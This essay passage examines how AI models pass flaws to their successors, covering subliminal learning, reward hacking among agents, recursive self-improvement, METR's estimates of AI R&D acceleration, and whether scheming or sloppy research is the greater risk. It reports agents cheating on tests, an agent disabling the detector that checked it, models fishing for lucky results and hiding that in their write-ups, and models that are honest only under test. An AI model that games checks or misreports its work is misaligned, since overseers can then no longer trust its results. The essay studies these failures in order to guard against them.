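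Part of the effect survived later training for helpfulness and safety. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with extra documents about aligned AI. But the model trained with extra documents about misaligned AI also ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

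If one model cheats and thousands of articles discuss it, its successors could therefore learn from those articles that AI systems cheat, even if developers exclude every word the older model wrote. Tice and colleagues trained only one generation, so they did not test whether this happens across generations. Their models were also small, and choosing between two written options is much easier than carrying out a harmful plan. Still, adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI, and adding them only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit.

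### Cheating that spreads without training

Traits can also spread between models working at the same time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents were told not to write code just to pass that test. Working alone, 7% of agents broke this rule. When the team's shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% broke the rule, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

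Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents limited the spread. Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and behaviour differed widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

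This kind of spread is fast but doesn't change the models' weights. In one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on the second problem.

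Subliminal learning, by contrast, changes the student's weights, so the trait can outlast the data that carried it. The two could combine if developers train a successor on work that a team of agents has marked as accepted. The acceptance rule would then act like the goblin reward, selecting cheats for the next model to copy. Vaid considers it an open problem whether this would cause lasting misalignment.

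### Does liking owls count as a value?

These traits are not all values. Pessimism about NVIDIA's shares is a belief, and would be a world-model error if it were wrong. The goblins were a habit of style, and nothing suggests that GPT-5.5 tried to steer conversations towards them. The reward favoured creatures in a way OpenAI did not want, but a model does not necessarily turn a fault in its training signal into a goal. Misalignment and sycophancy are closer to values, although Roe and colleagues measured them only in single replies. The cheating agents may have put passing tests above following instructions, or they may have taken the accepted cheat as evidence that the rule did not really apply.

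The experiments do not establish that a student's preference for owls is a value. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in such studies always favour the thing in question, so a student may acquire only a tendency to think of owls. A teacher that disliked owls would help to distinguish a value from such a tendency. If its students named the owl as their favourite animal, they would have learned the concept without the attitude. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues describe the traits they studied as simplistic.

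Arguments about goal preservation concern aims that guide an agent's choices in many situations and which it would act to protect. A preference that disappears from a student's answers when the system prompt changes is far from being such an aim. But the owl lineages show that a disposition can survive ten rounds of filtering and go undetected in an ordinary behavioural test, which would matter a great deal if the disposition were harmful. Malicious behaviour has already passed through filtered numbers in a single step, and Vo and colleagues list a harmful trait among the cases to test next over many generations.

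## Models that design their successors: how one kind of error becomes another

A trait passed on through training data usually stays the same, so a model trained on the output of an owl-loving model mentions owls. But when a model helps to design its successor, one kind of error can become another. A poor search for training methods or a mistake about what a test measures can produce a successor with the wrong goals. A model with the wrong goals can then report slanted findings, leaving everyone who relies on them with false beliefs.

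### The self-improvement argument

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion," as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to software in a 2008 essay, *Recursive Self-Improvement*. An AI that redesigns its own way of thinking gets better at making improvements, so progress in one round speeds up the next. Yudkowsky expected such a process either to stall or to keep accelerating, because a steady pace would require returns that diminish at just the right rate.

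In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) separates the argument into three assumptions: models can keep producing better models, each improvement leads to a bigger one, and friction does not wear down the gains.

The result depends mostly on the second assumption. Suppose the first generation gains 10 units of capability. If every later gain is 1.2 times the one before, ten generations add about 260 units. If the gains stay the same size, they add 100. If every gain is 0.8 times the one before, the total never passes 50, however many generations follow.

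These gains are net of mistakes. Suppose a model makes 100 changes to the training process, and 55 of them add a unit of capability while 45 remove one. The successor gains 10 units. If research gets harder and only 50 of the next 100 changes help, the gain is zero, even though the model works as fast as before. A test that catches 80% of the harmful changes makes the loop much more robust, raising the gain to 46 units in the first round and 40 in the second.

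The argument therefore assumes only that capability gains exceed the capability lost to each round's mistakes. A change that leaves the successor just as capable but a little less honest would pass the test and would not slow the loop. Good saw that control was a separate matter. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) quotes his line that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

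### Friction in the loop

Lambert believes self-improvement is real, but that losses will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. One source of loss is that agents can automate only a narrow kind of research. They are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on held-out text, but users do not always find a model with lower error more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together across many measures. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage after pretraining, lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at other tasks. He also expects more repeated work as companies put more agents on a problem.

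Anthropic reports another kind of friction, in which human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't become faster limit the speed of the whole. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the process would run only five times as fast.

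Some of this friction is human review, which is also the lineage's outside check. When people review code more slowly than a model writes it, the obvious way to speed up is to have a model review it. An automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That helps, since engineers had missed those bugs. But if model review replaced human review, the model that writes the code and the one that reviews it could share blind spots, as the two sides do when KataGo plays itself.

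Salvaggio doubts that a fully closed loop could improve at all. He compares it to a microphone next to its loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until only noise is left. He also points out that the agents working together today are mostly copies with the same training. The comparison fits a lineage that learns only from its own judgements, but it fits less well when a benchmark or a proof checker rejects bad changes. Models have improved fastest on tasks with such checks.

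Even if Lambert is right about the pace, models can still pass their flaws on to their successors. Slower progress mainly gives people more time between generations to find those flaws.

### How much of the research AI already does

By September 2026, AI led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development work and took part in 90% of it, according to company figures that Scribner reports. The most detailed outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

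METR's researchers studied internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attribute 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

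This is compatible with Anthropic's finding, two months earlier, of no sustained doubling due to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace would have reached about 1.2 times its old level without AI, so AI multiplied it by roughly 1.7. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

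Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its researchers saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

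METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured speed more directly in a small trial. Researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

Most of these figures come from tasks with a clear score, and they don't measure how many mistakes the faster research contains. In an earlier Anthropic study of weak-to-strong training, Claude agents tried to recover as much as possible of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the ceiling. Two human researchers recovered 23% of it in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every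 experiment. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A developer who had relied on the score alone would have been wrong about how to supervise the next generation.

The evidence on models' research judgement is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A Claude judge, given each session's outcome, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

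### A poor search produces wrong goals

Suppose a researcher model wants its successor to be honest and has a reliable test of honesty. It can choose from many training methods, 5% of which produce an honest model. If it tries 20 at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them works, compared with 0.6% if it tries 100. If none of the 20 works and it submits the best of them anyway, the successor will have a value error, even though the researcher model had the right goal and understood the test. Similarly, the formal result on optimisation error shows that an agent whose search is only slightly imperfect can adopt policies that eventually fail completely.

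Current agents do stop searching too soon. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

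The agent on one project had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests too small to show much, and both spent less than half of their budget for model use. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the questions.

Better criticism alone would not have saved the work. An AI reviewer raised many of the faults that the authors later found and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of changing course. Kirgis and colleagues caution that the reviewer might have rejected any paper, since it was never given a good one.

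The authors could recognise the failures quickly because they had worked on the same questions for months. When a model looks for a way to train its successor, there may be no one with that experience, and a weak method may look like the best anyone could find. Still, two projects are a small sample, and neither involved training a successor.

### A false belief about a test produces wrong goals

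In a second scenario, the researcher model searches thoroughly but misunderstands its test. It has 100 candidate successors. Half are honest everywhere, and half are honest only when they recognise a test. The always-honest ones pass 90% of the time, because they sometimes admit to things that lose them marks, and the others pass 98% of the time. Of the 94 candidates that pass, 49 are honest only when they recognise a test.

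One such selection does little damage, but the effect compounds if every generation repeats it and each successor resembles the model it came from. The odds in favour of test-dependent honesty then rise by about 9% per generation, and after ten generations 70% of models have it. The value error grows even though the false belief that causes it, held by the researcher model, stays the same size. The successors need not share that belief, and may have an accurate understanding of what the test measures, which they use to pass it.

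*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a small real example. In this system, coding agents modify their own code, and an archive keeps agents according to their scores on programming benchmarks. The agents change only the tools and instructions around a fixed language model. Some agents falsely claimed to have run software tests. The researchers asked the system to fix this, and scored agents with a program that looked for special markers in the records of tool use. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, which disabled the detector without solving the problem.

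The researchers discovered this because the system kept a record of every change. A loop that relied on the score would have selected this agent as the best parent for the next generation. The case shows how selection can favour bad behaviour when the people or models in charge trust a measure too much. It does not show that a lasting goal had formed, because the agent may have had no aim beyond raising its score.

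### Wrong goals produce false beliefs

A flaw in one model's values can also become a false belief in its successors. Suppose a researcher model cares more about reporting success than about being right. Its new training method has no effect, but scores vary at random between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The model trains 20 times and reports the best run, which will be about 1.9 points above the true average. Every figure in the report is real, but developers and later models, even those with good values, wrongly conclude that the method works. They build it into their own training and reject a better method that offers a gain of only one point.

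*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes models doing almost exactly this. The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that neither had seen. In the human-designed method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. By a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human-designed method's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

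Both models repeated near-identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both models also described at length mechanisms that did very little, and barely credited the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, but they can't tell how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherence.

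Newer models had probably seen the human method in training, but they did not fully solve the task either. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. These agents apparently still struggle to implement a known idea, so world-model errors about which ideas work are only part of what limits them.

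Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their two projects. If anything, their agents gave up attractive claims too readily. One possible explanation for the difference from Epoch AI's result is that Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a number, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had an open question and a critical reviewer. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the agents were different models.

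### Why conversion limits any ranking

The pass-on factor describes how one error affects its counterpart in the next generation. Conversion adds cross terms. Let w be the size of a lineage's world-model error and v the size of its value error, and suppose that

w(n+1) = 0.5·w(n) + 0.6·v(n)

v(n+1) = 0.6·w(n) + 0.5·v(n)

Each kind of error would halve every generation on its own. Without conversion, a lineage that starts with a world-model error of 1 and no value error would have an error of about 0.001 after ten generations. With conversion, it has about 1.3 of each, and both keep growing by about 10% per generation. The equations require a common scale for beliefs and values, which nobody has, so they only illustrate how two errors that would each fade alone can sustain each other.

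Any ranking of the three kinds therefore depends on what the system is allowed to do. For a single agent with fixed goals, we can sensibly ask which fault does the most harm over time. But when models design their successors, a false belief that would have been corrected within a year can shape a training run before then. Developers who discover that their honesty test was flawed can correct their own mistake, but the models they selected with that test keep their goals.

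If Yudkowsky is right that the world corrects beliefs more readily than goals, an error becomes harder to remove once it has turned into a value error. In that case, the decisions that set a successor's goals deserve particular attention, whatever kind of mistake might enter them. Search and beliefs still matter, because errors in them can produce bad goals.

Faults are also harder to diagnose when one kind of error becomes another. Developers who check the researcher model's values will find nothing wrong if its only fault was a misunderstanding, and retraining the successor against the same flawed test will repeat the damage. The flaw they see no longer resembles its cause, which is one way compounding misalignment could become less understood, as Anthropic warns it might.

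### Poor work or deliberate misdirection?

Researchers disagree about which of these conversions is the greater danger once models do alignment research, which aims to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth (2025) argues that disaster is most likely to come from "slop", meaning poor work that looks good. He is criticizing research on AI control, which develops safeguards against a model that may be deliberately working against its makers.

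In Wentworth's scenario, a company asks an early powerful model how to align a far more capable one. The hardest parts of that problem give little feedback, so the answer can be wrong without either the model or the company detecting the error, and the company discovers it only after building the more capable system. In the terms used here, an optimisation error or a world-model error has become a value error in the successor. Safeguards against sabotage would not have prevented this, because nobody lied.

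Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) treats both dangers as serious. He distinguishes empirical research, where experiments can show whether an idea works, from conceptual research, where people must mostly judge arguments. He expects empirical work to be easier to check and hopes that models doing it can help people develop ways to evaluate conceptual work. A scheming model makes all of this harder, because it may hold back its best work, sabotage the research or try to defeat the evaluation. He also warns that even trustworthy models might have too little time to do the work before more dangerous systems arrive.

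Part of the disagreement is about whether accidental errors are concentrated in the results that a safety plan depends on. If a plan depends on ten results, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong by accident, the plan has an 18% chance of depending on a false result. A scheming model could do the same damage by falsifying one result, and it would choose the one that reviewers were least likely to check. On these numbers, a scheming model is much more dangerous than one that makes only accidental errors. But if those ten results are also the hardest to get right, and each has a 50% chance of being wrong, the plan has a 99.9% chance of depending on a false result, and sabotage can add almost nothing to that risk.

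The remedies differ too. If errors are unintentional and scattered, developers can have several different models repeat each result and investigate when they disagree. Copies of a scheming model might deliberately agree on a false result, so their agreement would be weak evidence. Against such a model, developers need checks that it can't influence, such as people or weaker models they trust.

The observed failures are closer to poor work than to deliberate misdirection. Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote unconvincing papers that deceived nobody, and the transcripts of Epoch AI's agents plainly showed them fishing for good results. These failures are only weak evidence against deliberate misdirection in future models, because successful misdirection would be missing from the record. They also support Wentworth's view less than they seem to, since his scenario requires work good enough to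 fool experts.

A third possibility lies between scheming and random error. If training rewards research that reviewers approve, it removes the mistakes they notice and keeps those they miss. The remaining errors would be concentrated where reviewers tend not to see them, much as if a model had planned it, though none had. Safeguards designed only to detect bad intentions would miss these errors, and safeguards that assume errors are random might miss them too.

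### Changes to data and changes to design

*Supervising AIs Improving AIs* (2023), a research agenda by Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, tentatively argues that AIs which improve training data pose more risk than AIs which improve architectures and training algorithms. One reason is that data shape a model's behaviour more directly. An older network design may be worse than a newer one at learning from examples in a prompt, but there is little reason to expect it to be more hostile to users. It also argues that models were closer to automating data curation than algorithm design, and that new architectures seldom stop existing alignment methods from working.

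Pope's main example is a case of conversion, in which mistaken judgements about plausibility change how successor models learn to regard a group of people. A model with a slight bias against the group has to remove implausible texts from its successor's training data, and it rates favourable texts about the group as slightly less plausible than hostile ones. Suppose the data contain 1,000 of each, and the model removes 20% of the favourable texts and 10% of the hostile ones. The favourable share falls from 50% to 47%. If the next model is more biased and removes 25% of the remaining favourable texts and 8% of the remaining hostile ones, the share falls to 42%.

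The agenda describes a less obvious danger. Repeated training on self-chosen data could change what words mean to a model, which would make it harder for people to give it instructions or understand its reasoning. Mixing in older data can help. Pope cites an experiment in which a model kept almost all of its earlier abilities when 1% of the old training data stayed in the mix. But if the model chooses which old examples to keep, that choice can also amplify its bias.

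The later discovery of subliminal learning strengthens the argument about data, because even lists of numbers can pass a preference from one model to another. The argument about timing has held up poorly. Models now write most of Anthropic's code and run its experiments, so they work on algorithms as well as data.

The agenda counts loss functions as part of the algorithm, but changing what training rewards can alter a model's behaviour as directly as changing the data. OpenAI's goblins, for example, came partly from a reward. Some architectural changes could also matter for safety without favouring any particular values. If a new design let models reason in internal numbers instead of written words, people would lose one way to notice slanted research. Epoch AI's researchers identified the deliberate reruns partly by reading what the models had written. The claim is therefore most convincing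 for narrow technical changes, such as a faster optimiser, and much less convincing when applied to everything outside the dataset.

### Waiting before a new model joins the research

Each of these conversions can happen only if the older model influences the next one before anyone notices the older model's fault. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

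A two-week delay may be enough to find conspicuous faults. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after its public release, though a smaller group of testers might have taken longer to find the problem. In two weeks, a company could give the new model research problems with known answers and compare its reports with its logs, which would probably expose undisclosed reruns like those Epoch AI found. The company could also repeat the new model's experiments with a different model, or check whether the new model abandons a search early.

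The delay could easily be too short to find and fix slower or better hidden faults. OpenAI took about four months from first noticing the goblins to remove the reward behind them. A preference that appears only under an unusual prompt might not come up in two weeks of testing, and a model that recognises tests could keep passing them however long testing continues. If the company misunderstands what its honesty test measures, two more weeks of results from the same test will not correct the mistake, but a new test from people outside the company might.
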